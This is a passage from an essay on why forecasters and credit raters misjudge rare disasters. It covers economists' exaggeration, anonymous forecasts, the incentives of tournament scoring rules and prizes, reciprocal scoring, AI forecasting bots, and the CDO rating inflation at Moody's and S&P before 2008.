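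Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, tried to get around this by separating public news from private evidence in the same survey. Economists who simply overreact to news would overreact to both. Economists who want to stand out would give too much weight to private evidence and too little to public news, because public news moves everyone's forecast in the same direction. Gemmi and Valchev found the second pattern. Forecasters gave too little weight to the latest official data, and even less to the average forecast from the previous survey, which is the most direct public evidence of what their rivals think.

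Random error could still account for part of this. A revision is less likely to be random error when it follows public news than when it doesn't, so forecasts with a lot of random error would also seem to overreact more to private evidence. The preference for standing out is a plausible explanation, but these results don't establish it.

If economists do exaggerate, that probably doesn't explain why the consensus misses recessions. In the earlier example, everyone started out expecting growth of 3%, the true figure was −2%, and honest forecasts averaged about 2.4%. If each economist puts a weight of 27% on the private clue instead of 13%, the average falls to about 1.7%, which is closer to the truth. Individual forecasts get worse, but most of their extra errors cancel out in the average. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that exaggeration makes the consensus 30% to 100% more precise than if everyone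 reported their real beliefs. Neglecting public news could still do harm when the first sign of a recession is a bad set of official figures.

Forecasters who exaggerate to stand out do not usually come close to predicting a recession either. In the *Business Week* data, the average growth forecast was 2.7%, and the standard deviation of forecasts within a year was typically 0.84 percentage points. In an ordinary year, an economist who predicted a recession would therefore be more than three standard deviations from the average. An economist can stand out with a forecast of 3.5% at far less risk.

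### Named and anonymous forecasts

One way to separate these explanations is to compare named and anonymous forecasts. If economists shade their forecasts to protect or improve their reputations, they should do so less when they forecast anonymously. Lack of information and slow updating should affect both kinds of forecast equally, unless economists update slowly to avoid embarrassment.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts under code numbers, partly so that economists can give extreme views without worrying about the consequences. When Marinovic and colleagues compared it with a named survey, they found that the anonymous forecasts were more spread out. They suggested that the anonymous forecasters might be exaggerating more, which would be odd if economists exaggerate to get attention, since nobody knows who made an anonymous forecast. Economists may instead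 feel freer to report unusual beliefs when their names are hidden, which would mean that named surveys suppress some disagreement. The comparison isn't enough to decide between these explanations, because we don't know what each economist really believed.

A bigger problem is that many economists seem to send the same forecast to both kinds of survey. It saves them work, and they may worry that the survey's editor would notice a difference. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, an earlier paper by Clements, also raises the point that anonymity would then have little effect, because the anonymous forecasts would carry over any distortion from the public ones. Gemmi and Valchev present direct evidence that this happens. The anonymous survey is therefore a poor source of honest forecasts to compare with the public ones.

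Gemmi and Valchev turned instead to forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the Fed's interest-rate decisions. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for five years, so its economists have little reason to compete for publicity. They showed no sign of giving too much or too little weight to any kind of news. This is fairly good evidence that a public audience distorts economists' forecasts, but the Fed's large staff may simply make fewer random errors. The comparison also combines good and bad years, so it does not show whether secrecy would help economists predict recessions.

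Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* studies stock analysts after Thomson Reuters, a financial information company, made some of their research anonymous. The anonymous analysts then made less optimistic and more accurate forecasts than analysts who were still named. The effect was stronger for analysts who were hard to identify from other sources, as one would expect if anonymity was the cause. It was also stronger when the analyst's firm had no investment-banking relationship with the company being covered. Analysts whose firms did have one may have felt obliged to stay positive even when investors could not see their names.

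This supports the idea that some public optimism is a choice, and that analysts know more bad news than they publish. But anonymity has a drawback, which the economist Dean Croushore noted in 1993 when he described the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Forecasters can't take credit for a good forecast, and nobody can hold them responsible for a bad one. An economist who already fears a recession may report it more honestly in an anonymous survey, but has less reason to spend weeks finding out whether one is likely.

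## Forecasting tournaments and their prizes

Forecasting tournaments, unlike anonymous surveys, give forecasters credit for being right. Contestants state probabilities for dozens or hundreds of events, such as whether a prime minister will leave office by April, and the organisers later compare the probabilities with what happened. A contestant who sees a small risk can report it as 3%, but an economist cannot do this when a survey asks for a single growth figure. Well-known examples include the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a programme sponsored by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, and the online contests run by Good Judgment Open and Metaculus.

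### Two ways to score a probability

Most tournaments start from a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters can expect the best score by reporting what they believe. The commonest is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. (Some platforms double the figure, which changes nothing important.) If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, then, as Aldous (2019) shows in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the expected score is

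*p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²*

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, which comes from luck. The second term is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its expected value is

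*−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)*

As *q* rises, the expected penalty changes at the rate *(q − p) / (q(1 − q))*, which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at *q = p*, so the log score is also proper.

The two scores treat tail outcomes very differently. The table shows how much a wrong report adds to the expected penalty.

| True chance | Report | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty |
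|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

Suppose a contestant has one free evening, enough either to correct a ten-point error in a forecast of a close election or to find out that a disaster has a 1% chance rather than a 0.1% chance. Under the Brier score, the work on the election improves the contestant's expected score about 120 times as much as the work on the disaster. Under the log score, it improves it about one and a half times as much. The Brier score therefore gives contestants almost no reason to study rare events, even though it doesn't reward lying about them.

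The log score penalizes neglect of rare outcomes heavily, but the penalty can take many questions to appear. If a hundred independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none happens, and then a forecaster who said 0.1% throughout scores better than one who said 1%, under both the log and Brier rules. The expected gap between the two forecasters reaches twice the gap's standard deviation after about 1,100 such questions with the log score and about 2,000 with the Brier score.

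### How a prize undoes a proper score

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) report in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters outside laboratories are seldom paid directly for their scores. Organisers usually rank contestants and reward those at the top, because one big prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer. The Good Judgment Project named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference.

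A contestant who wants to win cares about outscoring rivals rather than about the expected score itself. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their own scores and beating a rival. They showed that such forecasters typically should exaggerate, moving their reports toward zero or one. Witkowski and colleagues give a simple case with one event and two forecasters, who put its chance at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. If the first forecaster instead reports something above 90%, they win if the event happens, and so expect an 80% chance of winning.

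For rare events, exaggeration usually means rounding down to zero. Suppose a tournament has ten independent events, each with a 5% chance, and an honest contestant reports 5% for all of them while a rival reports zero. The honest contestant has the better (lower) expected total Brier score, 0.475 against 0.5. But if none of the events happens, which has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰), the rival gets a perfect score and wins. If exactly one happens, the honest contestant wins with 0.925 against 1.

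Switching to the log score would not help. The rival would still win 60% of the time, and the risk of an infinite penalty would not matter to someone who gets nothing for second place, whatever the margin.

Adding questions helps the honest contestant if the events are independent. With 14 of these events, the honest contestant becomes the slight favourite. If each event has a 1% chance, this takes 69 events. But if the ten original events depend on the same crisis, so that either all happen or none do, the contestant who reports zero wins 95% of the time, and adding questions about the same crisis does not change that.

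### Calling a disaster to stand out

In a large field, the prize can also reward the opposite mistake, overstating the chance of a rare outcome. Suppose 100 contestants forecast a single event, a crisis next year, and all know it has a 5% chance. Those whose forecasts are closest to the outcome share €10,000. If everybody reports zero, they all tie and get €100 each. If one contestant reports 100% instead, that contestant has a 5% chance of taking the whole prize, so their expected winnings are €500.

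Other contestants would notice this and switch too, until five were predicting a crisis and 95 were ruling it out. Each could then expect €100, so switching would bring no further gain. An honest report of 5% would never win, because it would lose to the first group in a crisis and to the second in a calm year. Yet the average of all 100 forecasts would be 5%. Marinovic and colleagues describe a general version of this result, in which the share of contestants predicting each outcome matches its probability if the contest is very large and nobody has private information. A principal who sees every entry could work out the true risk, but one who listens only to the winner would hear either that a crisis was certain or that it was impossible.

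Which distortion prevails depends on how many contestants predict that the event won't happen. On a single question about an event with probability *p*, being the first to predict the event pays only if more than *1/p* contestants would otherwise share the prize. This threshold is 20 contestants for a 5% event and 100 for a 1% event. With fewer rivals, or with rivals who honestly report small probabilities, rounding down is the better strategy.

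Tournaments with many questions also let contestants gamble with less harm to their expected scores. Moving a fifty-fifty question to zero or 100% adds 0.25 to the expected Brier score, while reporting 100% for a 5% event adds 0.90. A contestant who needs luck will therefore usually gamble on the close questions. This suggests that in most real tournaments the prize encourages rounding down more than it encourages false alarms, although a contestant who is far behind near the end may still try a long shot.

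Some contestants do play this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, to predict college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Simulations by Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, suggest how much contestants can gain by misreporting their probabilities. In a ten-question tournament, the most successful contestants were skilled forecasters who randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. Honest forecasters of the same skill did worst, behind even the unskilled ones, a few of whom always got lucky. In another simulation, a contestant who knew the correct probability distribution for each of five questions could raise the chance of a top-three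 finish from 13.5% to 17.3% by distorting two answers.

Aldous found that an honest and nearly perfect forecaster may have almost no chance of winning a large tournament. He simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score. Among the many who were slightly wrong, a few happened to be wrong in the direction that events took. The effect mostly disappeared when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous assumed that contestants' errors were independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes.

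Real tournaments have found people with lasting skill. Aldous cites a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, which reported that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years across hundreds of questions. Their sustained accuracy is hard to explain if they earned the title mainly through luck or clever gambling. But most of those questions were not about rare outcomes, and a forecaster can be excellent on ordinary political questions while treating every 1% risk as zero.

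### Lottery prizes

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly the best choice. A contestant can choose among infinitely many reports, while the contest has only a few possible results, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. Their solution is to hold a lottery. With *n* contestants and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each contestant's chance of winning is

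*1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)*

The idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the rest comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). Contestants cannot change their rivals' scores, so they can improve their chances of winning only by raising their own expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, they maximise that score by reporting what they believe. If there are several events, the organiser averages each contestant's chances over all of them.

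When the score is one minus the Brier score, the lottery in the ten-event example raises the honest contestant's chance of winning from 40% to 50.1%. This removes the reward for rounding down but adds very little reward for getting the risk right. Correctly reporting a 1% risk as 1% instead of 0.1% would improve the chance of beating one rival by about 0.004 percentage points, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to spend a week studying a disaster. In a contest with 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning.

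A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the best forecaster almost always wins. But this guarantee holds only if the events are independent, and tail outcomes often share a cause. Both versions also need a score with a worst possible value, which rules out the log score. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest can favour the forecaster who is better by the log score. Organisers who want a truthful contest must therefore give up the scoring rule that best penalises neglect of rare events.

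Lotteries also don't change the incentive to build a reputation. Sempere and Lawsen point out that contestants may care more about being known as the top scorer than about the money, and suggest keeping the winners anonymous. Winners would then get no public credit, as in an anonymous survey.

### Asking more questions

Many organisers have relied on the simpler remedy of asking so many questions that skill outweighs luck. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) found in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, contrary to common belief, this can fail to make contestants honest even with an unlimited number of questions.

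In the main example, one contestant knows the true probability of every event and the others know nothing, so they report 50% every time. Suppose the true probabilities are all either 10% or 90%. The informed contestant has a better chance of winning by reporting 30% and 70%, halfway between the truth and the rivals' reports. This worsens the expected score but makes the score less variable, which protects a big lead, just as a football team that is well ahead slows the game down.

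With 32 questions, hedging raises the informed contestant's chance of beating a single such rival by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from about 99.9% to almost 100%, and leaves the organiser with forecasts that are wrong by 20 points. A contestant who even slightly dislikes lying might not hedge for so small a gain. But the same reasoning could lead a contestant to withhold a warning. If the leader of a tournament thinks a war has a 20% chance and every rival reports 2%, the safest way to keep the lead is to report something close to 2% as well.

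Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be nearly honest if each is quite uncertain about how the other will do and neither is a strong favourite. The upper bound on how far they distort their reports shrinks as questions are added, but halving it takes about 16 times as many questions. In a larger group of good forecasters, each has to beat the luckiest of the others, so they again have a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard during a contest, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind.

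### Faults in the platforms' own scores

Sempere and Lawsen also found problems that have nothing to do with prizes. At the time they wrote, Good Judgment Open averaged a contestant's Brier score over the days a question was open, and this made the score improper whenever a question could close early. Suppose a question will stay open for a year unless the event happens, and the event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and none after that. If it happens, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. A contestant choosing the report *q* for the first two weeks therefore wants to minimise

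*0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²*

A contestant who believes the chance is 10% does best to report 74%. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, a similar calculation gives a best report of about 88%. In these cases the score rewards contestants for overstating the chance of rare events. Forecasts on some questions, including one about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, started suspiciously high, but Sempere and Lawsen doubt that contestants did this deliberately.

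The fix is to weight each day by the question's planned length, as Metaculus did. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during the IARPA programme, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. The company's private platform for superforecasters used a proper score.

Contestants can also choose which questions to answer. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that its leaderboards rank forecasters by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. Suppose the crowd puts a disaster at 1%, and a contestant has worked out that the true chance is 5%. This could be the most valuable insight in the tournament, but it improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0016. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters typically beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question. If the ranking uses the average improvement, a contestant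 that good should skip the question, because answering it would probably lower their average. Organisers can remove this reason to skip by adding up the improvements instead of averaging them, and they can also require an answer to every question.

Ranking contestants against each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. Eight of the top ten had commented on fewer than a fifth of the questions they answered. Lichtendahl and Winkler proposed joint scoring rules meant to make forecasters cooperate. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying people partly for improving the group's forecast. Payments under this scheme have to follow the scores directly, so the organiser cannot fix the size of the prize fund in advance.

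Some contestants don't expect to still be competing when a question closes. A leading forecaster on another platform, CSET-Foretell, commented on a question about antitrust lawsuits that a "yes" would earn a lot of points soon, while a "no" could come only years later, when the score would probably no longer matter. For slow or rare dangers, the incentive usually favors "no" instead, because contestants earn points for predicting that nothing will happen long before a disaster can prove them wrong.

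### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Outside tournaments, people often check forecasts only when something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how this makes always predicting disaster a forecaster's best strategy.

Suppose a crisis has a 5% chance each year. An honest forecaster reports 5% every year and an alarmist reports 90%. In crisis years, the alarmist's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 and the honest forecaster's is 0.90, so a newspaper that looks for the person who predicted the last crisis will find the alarmist. Over all years, however, the alarmist averages 0.77 and the honest forecaster 0.05.

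Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation in which one forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the same forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the first forecaster. In the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. This reversal happens only when outcomes are hard to predict, as disasters usually are.

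They also describe a case in which forecasters risked more than their reputations. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors put seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for manslaughter. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. Scientists who remember the trial have good reason to issue more warnings, whether or not the evidence supports them.

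The remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. For products that sold nothing on a given day, even good forecasts could only err by being too high, because sales can't be negative. A fair test is to take all the products forecast to sell, say, five units and check whether they sold five on average. In the same way, a principal should take all the years in which a forecaster gave a 10% chance of a crisis and check whether crises came in about a tenth of them.

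Statisticians have designed weighted scores for principals who care mostly about extremes, and these scores remain proper. One of them applies the Brier score to a series of questions, such as whether output will fall by more than 2%, 3% or 4%, and counts only the severe thresholds. The principal has to calculate it for calm years as well as bad ones. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, this score put the extremist back in last place, with a penalty of 0.575 against 0.018 for the well-informed forecaster. But a forecaster who knew only the long-run average did almost as well as the well-informed one, with a penalty of 0.019. In further simulations, statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the right forecast than tests based on the ordinary log score. Weighted scores can stop alarmists from winning, but disasters are still too rare to provide much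 evidence about who forecasts them well.

### Questions about catastrophe

Some questions will never produce a usable score. If a tournament asks whether humanity will go extinct by 2100, a contestant can safely give a probability of zero, because nobody would be left to penalize a wrong forecast. Even for lesser catastrophes, the answer may come long after the contestants have retired. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions and propose adding measures that don't depend on the outcome.

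Their main proposal is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural choice for each is the most accurate answer. The organiser can pay the winners as soon as the forecasts are in.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that people don't just settle on an easy common answer, at least when they can research the question and expect others to do the same.

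It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, where the forecaster who matters most may know something the others don't. Suppose a biologist has reason to think a deadly pandemic has a 10% chance, and expects everyone else to say 2%. Under reciprocal scoring, the biologist should report 2%, unless the others are likely to discover the same evidence or the biologist can persuade them first. Discussion between the forecasters is therefore very important. Reporting 2% here is much like the reputational shading in the Milan experiment, except that the rules explicitly reward it.

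The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI made forecasts, argued in teams for months, and then forecast again. The organisers also asked them to predict each other's answers. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1% and the median specialist put it at about 6%, a gap that barely narrowed during the tournament.

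Incentives acting on either group could explain part of that gap. Superforecasters earned their titles on short-term questions, where rounding small risks down tends to improve scores, and may have kept the habit. Specialists have often built careers on the dangers they study, and people who think a danger is negligible seldom choose to specialise in it. The tournament can't separate these effects from honest disagreement about the evidence. It does provide a public record of each group's forecasts and reasons, which later researchers can check against shorter-term events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that better methods may bring only modest gains, limited to the next one to five years, though they think even those could save a great many lives.

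### AI contestants

AI systems now compete in these tournaments at about the level of professional forecasters. In September 2026 they took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August and found a statistical tie.

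These results are averages over many kinds of question, so they show little about how the bots treat small probabilities, and direct evidence on that is scarce. A bot has no career to protect, but its developers may want a prize and can program it to gamble, as Landgraf did with his basketball model. The choice of score also matters during training, because the Brier score penalises a model very little for confusing a 1% risk with a 0.1% risk, and the log score penalises it much more.

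AI forecasters have one practical advantage for studying rare events. A person might answer a few hundred questions in a year, which is too few to tell whether events given a 1% chance happen 1% of the time. A bot can answer thousands, and AI systems can now write questions in bulk. Researchers could therefore test a bot on 1,000 or 2,000 independent questions, which is impractical with people. They would still need enough questions about unrelated dangers, and a bot that judges the risk of a minister's resignation well may misjudge the risk of a financial collapse.

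## Credit raters and pollution auditors paid by the firms they judge

A company that sells bonds wants a high rating because it can then borrow more cheaply, whereas the organiser of a forecasting tournament doesn't usually mind whether a contestant answers 1% or 10%. The company also chooses and pays the agency that rates its bonds, an arrangement called the issuer-pays model. This is one case of the client-pays model, in which the party being judged chooses and pays its judge. Financial auditors work this way, and so do many inspectors of food, factories and carbon offsets.

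When the firm being judged pays the judge, the judge aims for the grade that keeps the client. In an invented example, an agency can earn $1 million by giving a $400 million bond the top grade. It thinks the bond deserves a lower one because there is a 2% chance that investors will lose half their money. Investors who trust the top grade won't ask to be paid for this risk, so the grade costs them $4 million on average. The agency loses nothing unless the bond fails, probably years later, and even then it loses only some future business. Because the chance of failure is only 2%, that loss would have to exceed $50 million to outweigh the $1 million fee.

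Agencies do have a reason to be accurate, since nobody would pay for a rating that investors ignored. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues, 2018) cites a model by Frenkel in which this reason is stronger when an agency serves many issuers that each bring it only a few bonds. Corporate bonds fit that description better than mortgage securities, which the same banks issued repeatedly. Treasury & Risk (2011) describes a study of Moody's ratings over 30 years in which 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, compared with 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. A single crisis accounts for much of the second figure, so it can't show by itself that the agencies were lenient.

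### How a rating became a target

Many of the worst losses of 2008 came from collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO buys a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs losses first, and the top one loses money only after the tranches below it are wiped out. According to Ichimura's *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), CDOs had led to write-downs of $34.1 billion at Citigroup, $33.2 billion at the insurer AIG and $26.1 billion at Merrill Lynch by October 2008.

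Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, explain how an agency decides how much of a CDO can have the top grade, AAA. It starts with a standard for how rarely AAA debt should default. For a seven-year CDO, the standard at Fitch, one of the three big agencies, was 0.08%. The agency then simulates the pool's losses thousands of times and finds the loss rate that the pool has only that chance of exceeding. This is the scenario default rate, or SDR, and

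*largest AAA share = 1 − SDR*

If the scenario default rate (SDR) is 30%, up to 70% of the collateralized debt obligation (CDO) can be rated AAA. The rating agency also tests whether the tranche would receive its payments on time in a range of bad conditions.

The chance that a large pool of loans loses 30% depends heavily on the default correlation, which measures how far borrowers tend to default together. Such a loss almost never happens if borrowers default independently, but it might if their defaults all depend on house prices. An analyst who chose a correlation for a pool of mortgage securities was therefore judging the risk of a rare outcome, a nationwide fall in house prices.

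Banks designed their CDOs to get the grades they wanted. The agencies gave them the rating software for free, so a bank usually had a good idea of the result before it asked for a rating, and could change the pool or the sizes of the tranches until the software gave the right grades. The prospectus typically made the sale conditional on particular grades from particular agencies. Between 1997 and 2007, 84.1% of rated CDO debt by value was AAA, compared with 11.6% of corporate bonds. The top layer of a poor pool can be safe if the layers below it are thick enough, so the high AAA share doesn't prove that ratings were inflated. But investors depended on the agency's estimate of how thick those layers needed to be. Benmelech and Dlugosz observe that a CDO holds hundreds of assets and takes a sophisticated model to value, so investors relied on the ratings as a focal point.

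A bank that has to fill a pool with assets of a certain grade also has a reason to choose the ones that pay the most, which will often be the riskiest. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer found in 2011 that mortgage securities inside CDOs did worse than other mortgage securities.

### Rating shopping

Rating shopping, which means asking several agencies for a rating and using the most favourable, can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, unbiased estimates of how much of a CDO deserves AAA, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest estimate will on average be about four points too high. Estimates differ more for complicated securities, so banks gain more by shopping for ratings on them. Before 2010, a bank that disliked a preliminary rating could pay a small fee to break the contract, and investors would never learn of the rating.

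Eric Kolchinsky, who had been in charge of rating CDOs of mortgage securities at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had been able to refuse only one deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings the deal needed.

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for evidence of ratings shopping in the downgrades that followed. Ichimura reports that they found tranches rated by only one agency, especially Standard & Poor's (S&P), were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were larger. One would expect this if a bank used a single rating because the other agencies had been less generous.

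In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied 2,790 CDOs with a longer record of downgrades and reached a different conclusion. Of the AAA debt rated by either Moody's or S&P, 84.7% had ratings from both. Investors accepted lower interest on debt with two ratings, but that debt later defaulted more often than debt with one. Shopping among honest agencies can't easily explain this. In the example above, if a bank needs two of the three agencies to agree, the size of the AAA tranche depends on the second-highest estimate, which is right on average.

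Alternatively, agencies may have relaxed their own standards to keep the business, which Griffin and colleagues call rating catering. Testing for this requires some idea of what an agency would have decided without a client involved.

### Ratings and the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang used the agency's main risk model as that benchmark. They obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the big agencies, which they and Nickerson later identified as S&P. The model was fairly conventional, and a simple simulation with the same average inputs nearly reproduced its results. Under the model, an average of about 63% of each CDO could be rated AAA, but the agency actually rated an average of about 75% AAA. It had adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases.

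The AAA tranche of an average CDO would therefore start to lose money once the pool had lost about 25%, whereas under the model it would have been protected against losses of up to 37%. The agency increased the AAA share most for the CDOs that did worst in the model. It added 26.8 percentage points to the 42.6% that the model allowed in the bottom fifth, and almost nothing in the top fifth.

The agencies had always said that a committee decides each rating and may consider things a model leaves out, such as the manager's experience or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang found that these factors did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with large upward adjustments also suffered worse downgrades than the others, when they should have done at least as well if the committees had been adding useful information.

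The agency also departed from its published default standard. In the published version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. This added about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share, less than the adjustments did. With both departures taken into account, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade. In their draft, Griffin and Tang estimated that the 916 CDOs were overvalued by $86 billion as a result. By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings remained.

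The agencies seem to have made some of the adjustments to match their competitor. Griffin and colleagues compared the assumptions Moody's and S&P made about the same 716 CDOs. Their default correlations differed by an average of 57%, and under a common model their assumptions implied AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5%, yet they nearly always gave AAA to the same tranches. When the Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upwards by about 7%. When S&P had the more generous assumptions, Moody's adjusted by about 3.5%. Both agencies' adjustments predicted their own later downgrades, which suggests that analysts weren't just learning from each other's work, since that should have improved the ratings.

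### Two teams with the same model

An agency's surveillance team monitors a security after the ratings team has graded it. At S&P, both teams used the same model, but only the ratings team dealt with the banks. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared the two teams' assumptions for 355 CDOs that the surveillance team reviewed within 180 days of the rating.

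The surveillance team's default correlations were about 15% higher on average. It judged the pool to be at least one notch worse in 36.8% of cases and at least one notch better in 9.9%. Its overall risk estimate was about 5% higher. The gap remained when Griffin and Tang looked only at CDOs whose pools were almost complete when rated, and only at the years before 2007, so changes in the pools or the market don't seem to explain it. The more the surveillance team raised the correlation, the more likely a CDO was to lose its AAA rating later.

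In about one CDO in five, at least one AAA tranche would have failed the agency's own test with the surveillance team's figures. The agency's analysts had recorded the danger, but it did not downgrade the tranches at the time. This is better evidence of a conflict of interest than the adjustments alone, because the comparison holds the agency, the model and the security constant. It is still not an experiment, since the teams differed in more than their contact with clients, although Griffin and Tang note that the ratings team was generally thought to have better pay and more staff.

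However, the 5% gap was small compared with what happened next, and honest use of the existing models would not have prevented most of it. Luo and Tang estimated that a model that allowed for hidden common causes of default and was fitted to adequate historical data would have reduced AAA debt by a further 12% on average. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard student thesis covering 735 CDOs, attributes their losses mainly to poor-quality housing debt from 2006 and 2007. Raters who believed that house prices would not fall everywhere at once would have given many of these securities high grades no matter who employed them.

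### Analysts who left and analysts who rose

Individual analysts could also advance their careers by moving to investment banks, which paid much better than rating agencies. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) traced 245 Moody's analysts who rated 24,406 securities between 2000 and 2009. Of the analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that brought deals to Moody's, including 13% who joined a bank whose deals they had personally rated.

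Kempf found that analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above that of colleagues rating similar securities at the same time were 78% more likely to be hired by a bank. Being generally optimistic in their ratings did not improve their chances. Kempf also estimated how analysts responded to better prospects of a bank job, using periods when banks were hiring more or when colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year were leaving for banks. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%, presumably because analysts worked harder to be noticed. Banning moves to banks could therefore make ratings less accurate.

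Rating analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to be hired by that bank. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before moving, but not those of other firms. Former analysts may also help a bank after it hires them. According to *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities*, issuers that employed more of them got more inflated ratings, especially on complex deals.

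These favours are too limited to explain what Griffin and Tang found. Only a minority of analysts went to banks they had rated, but more than nine in ten AAA-rated CDOs fell short of the AAA standard. A shortfall that widespread looks like firm-wide practice. Kempf's result is also less reassuring about rare outcomes than about ordinary ones, because she measured accuracy against other analysts at the same agency. If they all assumed that house prices would not fall, none of them would have looked less accurate than the others, much as a stock analyst is safe when everyone misses the same collapse.

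Kisgen and colleagues studied promotion inside Moody's among 177 analysts who rated the bonds of 1,843 companies between 2002 and 2011. They combined three measures of accuracy: whether share prices reacted strongly to an analyst's ratings, whether S&P moved towards the analyst's view after the two had disagreed, and whether bond yields moved towards it after such a disagreement. They counted analysts as pessimistic if they often downgraded companies whose ratings S&P had left unchanged, or gave lower ratings than a statistical model predicted.

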